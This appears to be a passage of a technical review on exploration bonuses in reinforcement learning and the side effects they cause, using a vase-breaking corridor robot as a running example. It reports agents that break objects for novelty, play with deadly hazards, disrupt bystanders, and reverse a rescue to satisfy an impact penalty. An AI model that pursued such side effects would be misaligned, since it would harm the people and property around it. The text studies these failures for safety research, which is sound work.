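Broad exploration does not guarantee that the policy will use what the agent learns. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines active exploration with a deliberately narrow model. The agent first learns a library of behaviours, such as ways of lifting objects, and prefers those that best reveal hidden properties such as weight. It then learns a DreamerV3-style world model and a mask that selects the parts of the latent state needed for the current task. The training objective rewards accurate prediction of the task reward from the masked state and penalises larger masks.

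Feng and colleagues formally define a variable as necessary if it directly affects the reward or if, one step later, it affects a variable that does. With only a delivery reward, the vase is not necessary. If the designers penalise breakage, the state of the vase becomes necessary, and so does anything that can break it in one step. The definition can still miss causes further back. If a knock makes the vase wobble and the wobble makes it fall, the definition includes the fall and the wobble, but not the force of the knock, unless that also matters in some other way. Feng and colleagues describe their learned mask as a practical approximation to this definition, so it may not include exactly the same variables.

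In a simulated task of stacking cubes, the masked state closely matched the positions and orientations of the cubes and the gripper. It did not capture the size of the objects or whether the gripper was open or closed, though closing the gripper could damage a fragile object inside it. The method matched the true variables better than Plan2Explore and the other baselines did. In further tests, removing the mask hurt performance on new combinations of objects and skills the most, so discarding information seems to help.

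In the vase example, this design could combine the damage a curious agent does while exploring with a reward-trained agent's tendency to ignore vases. The robot might break vases while it explores, and its underlying world model, which still reconstructs images, might learn to predict the breakage. But the policy and value function receive only the masked state, so once the robot starts delivering parcels, they could not use what it had learned about vases unless a later task caused the mask to include them.

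## Random network distillation and the agent that plays with danger

Random network distillation, a bonus that Burda and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures only how unfamiliar an observation is and uses no model of consequences. An agent trained with it can become good at surviving danger, but it may also keep going back to the danger when it has nothing left to gain there.

### Copying a random network

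The method uses two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns an observation x into a list of arbitrary numbers f(x). The predictor f̂ trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers. If an action leads to observation x′, the bonus is

‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖².

Networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the copying error is small for familiar observations and large for new ones. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with one other digit. Its error on unseen images of that other digit fell as they added more examples of it to the mixture. In theory, a predictor could learn to copy the target on every input, leaving nothing to count as new, but ordinary training did not generalise that far.

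The target always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor never has to guess a random outcome. The flickering lamp has only two appearances, so both soon become familiar and the bonus fades. A screen of static is harder to learn because every image is different. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, warn that the predictor's error in copying the target can stay high for random observations.

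This bonus does not train any network to predict that an ordinary step will break a vase. The predictor receives only a picture of the corridor after the step, without the action or the previous picture. Because it receives one frame at a time, while the policy receives four, it cannot detect which way an object is moving. After many breakages, it can match the target network's arbitrary outputs for a picture of a broken vase, but the policy is a separate network and never uses those outputs.

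Anything the agent knows about danger therefore comes from the policy's own experience. Training makes actions more likely if they led to new images or task reward. It also fits value functions, which estimate how much exploration bonus and task reward will follow from the current situation. These estimates are the closest the agent comes to foresight. If breaking vases has recently brought a large bonus, the estimated bonus rises as the robot approaches a vase, but it would rise in the same way if the robot were about to enter a new room.

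### Scores in 2018 and since

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. In 2018, the agent with the new bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even without any reward from the game, agents consistently found more than half of them. The bonus also raised the score in Venture from 0 to 1,859, but in Pitfall! the agent still found no positive reward.

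Burda and colleagues tested the effect of predicting consequences by changing only the predictor. They gave it the previous observation and the action, and had it predict the target network's output for the next observation, so it had to learn what actions lead to. This agent got stuck between two rooms and scored only 400. The agent whose bonus did not depend on predicting consequences explored far better.

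The agent still struggled when early choices had consequences much later. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last room lies behind two locked doors. To reach that room, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The bonus gave it too little incentive to save keys, so it rarely found this strategy. The delivery robot has even less reason to plan ahead to avoid breaking a vase, because a broken vase never affects its reward, while a used key does affect the agent's later score.

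Later agents scored much higher. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argued that earlier agents lose track of promising places and fail to get back to them. Their method, Go-Explore, stores the states it has visited, returns to one of them and explores from there. Mhammedi and Cohan's method, GowU, still uses the copying error to measure novelty but does not train a policy to seek it. It runs many games at once with mostly random actions, and when the agent dies in one, that game resumes from the position of the most promising survivor. Both methods then train a policy on the best runs they have found.

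| Agent | Mean score in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
| Random network distillation (2018) | 8,152 |
| MEME, a later agent with an exploration bonus | 9,429 |
| BYOL-Explore with hindsight | about 14,500 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
| GowU (2026) | 196,312 |
| Go-Explore, told the agent's room, position, level and keys | 1,731,645 |

The last score is above the human world record of 1.2 million. However, both search methods restored saved simulator states in these experiments, and a robot that has broken a real vase cannot do that. Among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, Wayfarer has the best results on ten of the hardest Atari games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) introduced it in October.

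### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the task rewards it knew how to get reliably, it often settled into playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall! and called it "dancing with skulls".

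"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tentatively suggests that the agent plays with danger because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in its past experience. A rough calculation shows how danger could keep a state novel. Suppose each moment beside a skull has a 20% chance of killing the agent, so a visit lasts five moments on average, while a visit to a safe ledge lasts 500. After equally many visits, the predictor has trained on 100 times as many images of the ledge. If the bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, as in some count-based methods, the agent's bonus per moment is ten times as large beside the skull.

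This gap should narrow as the agent learns to survive, because longer encounters with the skulls produce plenty of images of them. It might not close quickly, partly because the method divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much the total bonus varies. When everything is fairly familiar, this scaling can keep the remaining differences large enough to affect what the agent does.

Besides danger, visual variety may help explain this behavior. The skulls move and the bridges appear and disappear, so the agent sees more varied images there than on an empty ledge. Comparing a deadly skull with a harmless one that moves in the same way would separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test. It also doesn't report how often the agent danced or how often it died doing so.

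A plot of the bonus over a single game supports the link with danger. In this game the agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. Many of the peaks in the bonus came at recognisable events, including four lost lives and eight narrow escapes. The bonus was high in both cases, so any preference for escaping had to come from what happened next.

The agent's dance with the skull shows that an agent can handle danger skilfully without a model that predicts it. The agent jumps over the skull repeatedly, so it must have learned when to jump. But it used this skill to stay close to the skull, where one mistimed jump would be fatal.

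### What game over costs

How much risk a curious agent takes depends on how its designers treat the end of a game. An episodic return counts only the reward the agent can still collect before the game ends, while a non-episodic return also includes reward from later games. Burda and colleagues illustrate the difference with a player called Alice, who tries a risky manoeuvre to reach a secret room. If she counts only the current game, she loses all future reward by dying and may become too cautious, even though she would only have to play through the beginning again.

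Suppose the manoeuvre kills her with probability p. Let W be the future bonus if she succeeds, C the future bonus if she stays where she is, and S the future bonus from a new game. Ignoring the discount for a single step, she should take the risk if

(1 − p)W > C with an episodic return, or

(1 − p)W + pS > C with a non-episodic return.

With p = 0.7, W = 10, C = 4 and S = 3, the left-hand side is 3 in the first case and 5.1 in the second, so only the non-episodic Alice takes the risk. If the start of the game becomes so familiar that S falls to 1, her total drops to 3.7, which is below C, and she stays put too. If she is stuck somewhere even duller than the start, dying becomes attractive to her.

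Agents with a non-episodic bonus explored more rooms than agents with an episodic one. The difference was clear when the game gave no reward and smaller when it did. The task reward stayed episodic, because an agent could otherwise collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. The agent therefore used two value functions, one for each kind of reward, and added their estimates. Its bonus was non-episodic in the main comparison of scores, so even losing its last life did not cut off future bonus. No one has tested whether an episodic bonus would have stopped the dancing.

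### Boredom as a reason to stay alive

The study of 54 environments, also from 2018, went further and removed the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score. Burda and colleagues argue that without the signal, a curious agent has no reason to avoid dying unless what follows is dull.

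In practice the agents did avoid dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout it also restored the wall of bricks to its familiar starting pattern. Pathak and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for their Mario agent, which learned to dodge enemies without any reward for surviving. An agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, and the curiosity reward from that part runs out.

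This caution depends on the start of the game being familiar. The start is still novel to a new agent, and it may stay novel if each game begins in a freshly generated level. The caution also depends on the period over which the bonus measures novelty. *Never Give Up* (2020) combines novelty over the agent's whole life with novelty within the current episode, which rewards the agent for visiting many different states in each episode. Under such a bonus, the start of a new game can be rewarding again, so an agent with a non-episodic return has less reason to avoid dying. The effect on the vase could be worse, because if the bonus registers the vase and each run begins with a new one, breaking it is novel within every run and the reward for breaking it need never disappear.

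### Harm to others

Breaking a vase does not send the robot back to the start. If the camera shows the vase, the rest of the corridor looks new after the vase breaks, so the bonus at first rewards breaking it, just as a bonus based on visit counts does. Once both versions of the corridor are familiar, the bonus gives the robot no reason to break the vase or to protect it.

The robot would also be careful with the vase if breaking it led to a dull situation. If staff sent the robot back to its dock whenever they noticed a breakage, it would have a reason to avoid breakages they would notice. Curiosity could also protect something that is more interesting intact. In a two-player version of Pong, Burda and colleagues had one curious agent control both paddles, without any reward for scoring. The rallies grew so long that they eventually broke the game's emulator. A long rally may have offered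 the agent more variety than starting again after a point.

The same motive can lead an agent to harm others. In Mario, a curious agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game found 11 levels and some secret rooms, and learned to defeat bosses. An opponent's survival affects the agent's bonus only through what the agent will see afterwards.

### Later measurements of risk-seeking

Few researchers have measured this kind of risk-taking since. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, describe agents with this bonus as "risk seeking" once they have used up the easy rewards, but say that empirical study of such problems "remains sparse". They tested the bonus in a small grid world where the agent must walk past a cliff to reach a goal. Over ten runs, the agent with the bonus explored instead of reaching the goal, and its average task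 reward was significantly lower than without the bonus. The test shows that the bonus can distract an agent, but provides little evidence about whether the agent is drawn to the cliff itself.

Their remedy gives the agent the bonus as usual, then subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting, at the last step of the episode. The bonus can still guide early learning, but it adds up to zero over an episode, so the best policies are the same as for the task reward alone. Averaged over ten runs, a version that also subtracted the average bonus at each earlier step did as well as the agent without a bonus. With this correction, an ideal agent would have no lasting reason to dance with skulls, but it would still have no reason to spare the vase, because the task reward doesn't depend on the vase.

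The clearest measurements come from *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), which rewarded agents for reaching states familiar from the current episode and compared them with agents using random network distillation or the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. None of these agents received a task reward. A simulated humanoid had to keep its balance while sliding towards a cliff, standing on a moving treadmill, or standing on a pedestal as objects pushed and hit it. The familiarity-seeking agents fell less often than the novelty-seeking ones, which jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, "maximizing the variety (and quantity) of falls". In two Doom scenarios, the novelty-seeking agents also became worse at avoiding fireballs as training went on.

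The difference in environments could explain why these agents were less cautious than those in Atari games. In many Atari games, an agent has to survive to see anything new, but a humanoid needs no skill to fall in countless ways that all look different. Berseth and colleagues chose environments where disruptive events happen on their own, and they expected their method to do poorly in most Atari games. The comparison therefore shows that boredom does not reliably keep a curious agent safe, but it does not measure how often such agents take risks in general.

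Other ways of exploring can produce more cautious behaviour. Wayfarer learns skills that take it towards distant parts of its environment. Lintunen and Machado took two skills learned when the agent had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge and tested them in rooms it had never visited. With both skills, the agent avoided deadly skulls without further learning. They present this as anecdotal evidence, but it suggests that a policy can remain cautious in new places without a model that predicts death. Because the skills reward the agent for travelling far, it has a reason to get past a skull rather than play with it.

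Mhammedi and Cohan's GowU avoids danger by following explicit rules. It uses the same copying error that drew the 2018 agent to skulls, but it discards any copy of the game that loses a life, however novel its position. In Pitfall! it also discards copies that lose points. In a simulated maze it discards runs where a four-legged robot flips over, and in tasks with a robotic hand it discards runs where the hand loses contact with the object. The designers could add a rule against breaking vases, but only if they thought of vases beforehand and the simulator recorded when one broke.

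## Bonuses that pay the agent for changing its surroundings

Random network distillation rewards an agent for breaking a vase only because the corridor looks new afterwards. Other bonuses reward the change itself, so they can reward side effects directly. The reasoning is that changing the world, for example by opening a door, usually gets an agent further than wandering about.

### Large changes

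Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, proposed a bonus called Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration:

bonus = ‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)‖ / √N(s_{t+1}),

where φ(s) stands for the features of state s and N counts visits to the new state during the current episode. The count stops the agent from collecting the same bonus by going back and forth between two states. The features come from an inverse and a forward model, so they may leave out the vase if the robot's movements already reveal its action.

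A bonus based on prediction error shrinks as the forward model improves, but a bonus for changing the surroundings need not, because a door looks different open and closed however well the agent knows it. Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that their bonus stayed high after 100 million frames of training, while the others they tested soon fell to very low values. They worked mainly in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with doors, keys and boxes, where each episode had a new layout. The table shows the average bonus per action in a maze of seven rooms.

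| Bonus | Opening a door | Moving forward | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| Random network distillation | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |

RIDE was the only method to solve the hardest tasks. Without any task reward, its agent explored all ten rooms of new mazes, while the best of the other agents got only as far as the fourth. In Super Mario Bros., all the methods did about equally well.

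Suppose the corridor robot's features are its position and a number that is 0 if the vase is intact and 1 if it is broken. A careful step into position 5 changes only the position and earns a bonus of 1. An ordinary step changes both and earns √2 ≈ 1.41. The count restarts each episode, so if each episode begins with a new vase, breaking it earns the extra 0.41 every time.

### Rare changes

Large changes are not always the interesting ones. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, give the example of a grid world that encodes the agent as 10 and a key as 5. Measured by distance, moving about then counts for more than picking up the key. Their method, Change-Based Exploration Transfer (C-BET), rewards rarity instead:

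bonus = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c)),

where N(s′) counts visits to the new state and N(c) counts how often the same change has occurred. A change is the difference between the panoramic views before and after the step. To keep the bonus from fading to zero, the method resets all counts at random moments.

The agent first explores without a task. Its exploration policy then stays fixed and guides a second policy that learns from the task reward. Parisi and colleagues trained agents in three MiniGrid environments and tested them in ten, including seven new ones. Before any training on the task reward, only the C-BET agent interacted with objects and reached goals in all ten. In realistic simulated rooms, it visited more than twice as many states as the agents with other bonuses.

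A softmax turns the sum of the two policies' scores for each action into a probability, so the odds between two actions grow exponentially with the difference in their summed scores. Suppose exploration has taught the robot to score the ordinary step into position 5 two points above the careful one. Both steps are worth 0.729 in task reward, so cancelling that preference in the second policy would not increase the reward. When the robot steps forward, it then chooses the ordinary step with odds of e² to 1, or about 88% of the time, even though it no longer receives a bonus.

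Parisi and colleagues warn that objects that made the agent curious during exploration may be harmful, and that a self-driving car must not run over pedestrians out of curiosity. They suggest letting the exploration policy's influence decay if it conflicts with the task. That would remove the robot's preference for breaking the vase without making it prefer to leave the vase intact.

Ferrao and Cunha (2025), in *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, added the C-BET bonus to the world-model agent DreamerV3. Over five runs each, the bonus modestly raised scores in Crafter but lowered them in a MiniGrid task of finding a key and unlocking a door. They also had the agent explore first and learn the task afterwards, with one run per setting, and in MiniGrid this agent scored almost nothing for the first 200,000 steps of the task.

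For this second experiment, Ferrao and Cunha used two complete agents, each with its own world model, and combined only their preferences over actions. If the exploring agent has learned to predict breakages, the task agent inherits the exploring agent's preference for ordinary steps but not its predictions. Ferrao and Cunha measured only scores, so we don't know whether the bonus improved either model's predictions of side effects.

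### The same quantity with a minus sign

Safety researchers have proposed measuring change in order to discourage it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a very simple version that penalises the distance between the present state and the initial one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form as a task reward minus β times a deviation d from some baseline state. With ω as the weight of the RIDE bonus, the two total rewards are

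impact penalty: r − β d(s_{t+1}, baseline),

RIDE: r + ω ‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)‖ / √N(s_{t+1}).

If d is the distance between features and the baseline is the previous state, both formulas measure the same change, apart from RIDE's discount for repeated visits. For an ordinary step into position 5, RIDE then adds 1.41ω to the reward and the penalty subtracts 1.41β.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend a different baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at the last step. In a corridor where nothing moves by itself, this is the previous state, so the two baselines are the same. They differ when the surroundings change on their own. If someone carries the vase away while the robot rolls past, RIDE may reward the robot for the change, but a penalty using the recommended baseline would not penalize the robot for it.

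A poor baseline can make a penalty harmful too. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the rescued vase counts as a deviation. Under several penalties with this baseline, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

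Both formulas also depend on how the state is represented. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing. Distance alone doesn't measure whether a change can be undone. In RIDE, mending a vase is as large a change as breaking it. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many states the agent can no longer reach. A robot that breaks the vase can no longer reach the eight states with an intact vase, half of the corridor's sixteen, so its deviation is 0.5. If we ignore travel time, a careful step has a deviation of 0.

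RIDE reduces its bonus each time the agent returns to a state within an episode, but the penalty for breaking a vase does not shrink with repetition.

### The first hundred vases

How long a robot goes on breaking vases depends heavily on this discount. Suppose that breaking a vase now delays the robot at a cost of 0.1, that careful steps earn no bonus, and that the n-th breakage in its whole training earns 1/√n. Breaking the vase pays if

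1/√n > 0.1, that is, if n < 100.

The robot gains from each of the first 99 breakages and neither gains nor loses from the hundredth. The first 99 earn a total bonus of about 18.5 and incur a total penalty of 9.9. If an ordinary step always breaks a vase, the robot could have learned that from the first breakage.

If the count restarts in every run, as it does in RIDE, the bonus for the first breakage is always 1, so the incentive to break the vase never fades. Under C-BET, if the agent passes position 5 once per run, both counts equal n at the nth breakage and the bonus is 1/(2n), which exceeds 0.1 only for the first four breakages. But Parisi and colleagues allow the counts to be reset with a probability of up to 1 − γ per step, or once every 100 steps on average for γ = 0.99. A delivery takes seven steps, so the incentive could return about every 14 deliveries.

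An impact penalty of 0.4 per breakage would reduce the number of profitable breakages from 99 to three. Preventing even the first would require a penalty of at least 0.9. If the count restarts in every run, the robot would still break every vase under any penalty below 0.9.

### Empowerment

Empowerment, the bonus that discouraged inspection in the alarm machine, is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. It depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, write it for a single step as

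E = max over p(a) of I(S_{t+1}; A_t),

where p(a) is a probability distribution over actions, A_t is the action, S_{t+1} is what the agent senses next and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If outcomes are certain, E is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

At position 4 with the vase intact, the robot can reach three states: position 3 with an intact vase, position 5 with an intact vase, or position 5 with a broken one. Its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Once the vase is broken, both forward steps lead to the same state, so empowerment at position 4 falls to 1 bit. A robot that maximises empowerment one step ahead would therefore keep returning to position 4 and leave the vase whole.

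This fits Krakovna and colleagues' view that maximising empowerment would discourage irreversible side effects, though they add that it would encourage interference. In another of their grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent that values its options has a reason to take the dish before the person eats it. The agent could also destroy one thing and replace it with another that offers as many options, without losing empowerment.

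Empowerment also doesn't measure how large an action's effects are. Amodei and colleagues imagine a button that cuts the power to a million houses. The agent can only press it or not, so the button adds at most one bit of empowerment. They considered penalising empowerment to limit an agent's influence, but noted that the agent might then destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. The corridor robot would have this incentive, since breaking the vase lowers its empowerment at position 4 by 0.58 bits.

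In practice, agents that seek empowerment rearrange their surroundings. Salge and colleagues placed agents in a three-dimensional world of blocks and counted only the locations each agent could reach. The agents restructured the world to suit their own bodies. How a person wanted the blocks arranged would not have affected the result.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to larger environments. The method learns a set of skills, estimates empowerment from how many distinguishable skills the agent can carry out from a state, and trains a second policy to reach states where that estimate is high. This also rewards staying alive, because death removes all control. In a fast version of Crafter, the agent completed seven or eight of 22 achievements per episode without a task reward, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration method. It gathered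 materials, made tools, killed zombies and built a house out of plants and crafting tables.

The result depends on which variables the designers count. Ji and colleagues counted only the agent's inventory in Crafter, because counting health could have taught the agent to lower its own health. In a simulated arena with a ball, an agent whose empowerment covered all 42 variables went to the middle, while one whose empowerment covered only the ball's position went to the ball. A robot would likewise have no reason to preserve a vase that its designers didn't count.

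Empowerment can favour caution more strongly if the agent's surroundings are dangerous. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) found that a simple agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed where it started in a grid world with lava and never died. But an agent may gain options by reducing other people's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) notes that research on side effects has typically dealt with passive things such as broken objects, and it examines effects on bystanders instead.

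### Rewarding surroundings that stay the same

The familiarity-seeking agents of Berseth and colleagues minimise surprise. Their reward is

r = log p(s),

where p is a probability model fitted to the states seen so far in the episode. If the model is a Gaussian with mean μ and a fixed variance σ², this becomes

r = −‖s − μ‖² / (2σ²) + a constant,

which is an impact penalty whose baseline is the average state so far. Suppose the robot has seen an intact vase at four moments and gives it a probability of 5/6 of being intact at the next. For the vase alone, a careful step earns ln(5/6) ≈ −0.18 and an ordinary step ln(1/6) ≈ −1.79, so the robot has a reason to step carefully.

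In Tetris, where an unattended board fills up, Berseth and colleagues' agent learned to play almost perfectly. Agents with novelty bonuses built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores fell. Berseth and colleagues' agent can also accept short-term surprise to reach a more stable situation. In a maze where enemies chased it, the agent searched for doors to a safe room, although it needed an additional count-based bonus to discover that strategy.

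Other researchers have added the reward to a task's own reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) reports that doing this with a weight of about 0.12 made energy consumption more consistent in a simulation.

An agent may still have to do damage to keep its surroundings stable. In one Doom scenario, Berseth and colleagues' agent learned to shoot enemies. The flickering lamp in the corridor adds ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 to the robot's reward at each step for as long as the lamp works. If the robot could smash the lamp, doing so would keep it dark and shrink the penalty towards zero. The robot would also have a reason to stop someone from mending a vase that had been broken since the start of the run.

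### What the agent must represent

RIDE can reward a breakage only if its features differ between an intact and a broken vase, and C-BET only if its counter registers the change. Both compute the bonus after the step, so neither requires the robot to predict the breakage. RIDE trains a forward model, as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module does, but in both the policy does not use it. Surprise minimisation requires a model of which states are usual. That model can mark a broken vase as unusual without predicting what would break it.

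Empowerment requires more of an agent, which, according to Salge and colleagues, needs a causal model of how its actions affect what it will sense. To work out that it has three options at position 4, the robot must know before it moves that an ordinary step breaks the vase and a careful one does not. The robot therefore foresees the harm, provided the designers count the vase among the variables that matter.

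But the robot values the intact vase only as an option, and would give it up for a better option. None of these rewards indicates whether people want a change. Raileanu and Rocktäschel left distinguishing desirable from undesirable impact to future work. Designers could instead use the features from a RIDE agent in a penalty. If those features included the vase, the penalty would discourage the robot from breaking it, but would also discourage the robot from moving it to safety.

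## Lava, ice and the cost of learning about irreversible harm

A robot that breaks a vase can keep learning, and in most of the experiments so far an agent that died started again. But outside a game, some mistakes end the agent's chance to learn. Mantiuk and colleagues built their grid world to compare several bonuses when there is fatal danger.

### A grid with lava and ice

The grid contains walls, ice and lava. Lava ends the episode, and on ice the agent cannot control where it ends up. The agent starts in a corner behind a narrow gap between walls and lava. A larger area lies beyond the gap, and the agent can reach it by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer but reliable route. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right.

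The first agents were tabular, which means that they kept separate counts for every combination of position and direction. They received no task reward. Their bonus was one of the following:

- novelty, the negative logarithm of the share of past visits spent in a state;
- information gain, the expected change in the agent's predicted transition probabilities;
- empowerment, the control its next action gives it over the next state;
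- the sum or the product of information gain and empowerment.

Each agent ran for 10,000 steps in each of five random rounds. The agent that used only information gain discovered the most states, but it often died by slipping from the ice into the lava while trying to predict the ice. The agent that used only empowerment stayed in its starting state. The agent that used the sum of the two had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths. It explored most of the grid but avoided the ice once it learned how little control it had there. The paper plots the numbers of discoveries and deaths but does not list them.

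In theory, information gain stops rewarding noise once the agent knows the odds, but on this ice the agent risks death to learn them. Suppose a slide from one tile ends in lava one time in ten. To estimate that chance with a standard error of 0.03, the agent needs 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² = 100 slides, about ten of them fatal. A standard error of 0.003 takes 10,000 slides and about 1,000 deaths. The rough estimate is enough to avoid the tile, but the bonus still gives the agent a small reason to refine it, and dying only returns the agent to the start.

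The agent is also slow to learn about the danger. Mantiuk and colleagues gave each observation 100 times the weight of the model's entire starting guess, so after one slide the model gives the same outcome a probability of about 99%. If the first slide past the lava is safe, the agent is almost certain that the next one will be too. Once it has fallen in, its counts include the fall and it can predict another, but the bonus may still make the risk worthwhile.

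The empowerment agent stays put because its estimated empowerment is lower in states it has never tried. On ordinary floor, its three actions lead to three different states even when a wall blocks the way forward, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In an untried state, the model predicts the same outcome for every action, so the estimate is zero.

If information gain is added to the reward and the grid has 400 states, the agent expects about 8.5 bits from trying an action for the first time, which is easily enough to draw it out of its corner. As that reward fades, empowerment, which is lower on ice than on floor, makes up more of the total.

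### When the agent learns its own states

Mantiuk and colleagues then gave the bonuses to DreamerV3, which had to learn its own summary of the situation from images. These agents ran for a million steps. The agent with only the empowerment bonus explored its starting room but never got through the gap. Combining empowerment with information gain helped less than it had for the tabular agents.

One reason may be how they calculated information gain. The Dreamer agent's bonus is

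KL(state inferred after seeing the next image ‖ state predicted before seeing it),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This measures how much the image reveals about the present state, which can differ from how much the agent learns about the way its environment works. If the agent's summary includes the flickering lamp, the bonus is one bit for every flicker, even after the agent knows the odds. Mantiuk and colleagues did find that the agent fixated on walls that moved at random.

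The novelty bonus failed because the world model's summaries of familiar scenes kept changing slightly during training, so these scenes kept counting as new. The novelty agent saw the least varied images and chose the least varied actions.

A later test used four simpler kinds of environment, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. In the harmful ones, agents lost task reward for touching lava or balls. The agents first trained with only an exploration bonus, then moved to new layouts with only a task reward. Novelty and information gain worked best in predictable environments, while empowerment worked better in random ones. Combinations of two bonuses generally did at least as well as either one alone.

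The test shows that the best bonus depends on the environment. Mantiuk and colleagues measured the agents' scores but not how well they predicted harm, so we can't tell whether agents that had died more often were better at predicting lava.

### Saving the trap for last

An agent can avoid getting trapped early by planning its exploration. In *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration*, Loxley (2025) studied agents that maximise the information they gain in a fixed number of steps. In his simplest example, one action leads from the first state into a trap. An agent that considers only the next step enters the trap on its first or second move. An agent following the best 20-step plan explores the first state for six or seven steps before entering the trap.

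In a 5 × 5 maze with three traps, an agent following Loxley's planned policy avoided all the traps for 383 of its 400 steps, then entered one and spent the last 16 steps there. Outside the traps, the agent had 85 transitions to learn about and had tried each about 4.5 times on average. The trap offered four new transitions, and 16 steps were enough to try each four times. An agent that values only information has reason to enter a trap, and the best time to do so is when few steps remain.

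The corridor robot could treat its vase in the same way. If its goal is to learn about all sixteen states in a fixed number of steps, it should first study the corridor with the vase intact, then break the vase.

### Why an agent that learns everything tries the trap

The theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved about curiosity and destruction applies to agents with no deadline. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities as precisely as desired. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

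V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 with probability 1.

Here h_t is the history up to step t, V^π is the agent's expected discounted reward from then on, and V* is the highest expected discounted reward any policy could achieve after the same history. Both values lie between 0 and 1. The comparison starts from the agent's present situation, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal if no policy could do better there.

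Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is never permanently available (the No Heaven Assumption). Under this assumption, such an agent makes every event either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps meeting some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would cause the event with a probability above some ε > 0. If the agent's own destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because any capable agent in the real world would be able to destroy itself.

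The first step of the proof is to show that the agent must try every plan infinitely often if the opportunity keeps coming back, although the tries may become rarer and rarer. Suppose instead that it tries some such plan only n times. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the plan's next try, and then give maximal reward forever. This environment is computable and fits everything the agent has seen. An agent that never tries the plan again would fall short of the best possible value there, which contradicts its guarantee.

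If each try causes the event with probability at least ε > 0, the chance that it never happens in N tries is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. With ε = 0.01, that chance is at most about 0.004% after 1,000 tries.

The argument applies whether or not the event is bad for the agent. A strongly asymptotically optimal robot cannot rule out that the next broken vase will bring endless reward, so it will eventually break one unless vases become inaccessible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) had earlier proved, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, that the information-seeking agent Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal. A similar theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time, such as one that uses posterior sampling.

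However, the guarantee that leads to the trap is extremely demanding, because it covers even environments designed so that cautious agents do badly. An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always earns 0.5 and a risky one. The risky action either always earns 0, or earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. With γ = 0.9 and their starting probabilities, trying the risky action once at the beginning raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failure at step 100, another try is worth less than 0.46, so the agent does better by staying with the safe action.

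Whether stopping protects an agent depends on its beliefs. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), ordinary Bayesian agents that wrongly thought their world was mostly safe kept choosing a rewarding option that hid a trap. A more cautious agent, which did not commit to a single probability of danger, avoided this but lost considerably more reward than the others when the chance of a risky world was only 1%.

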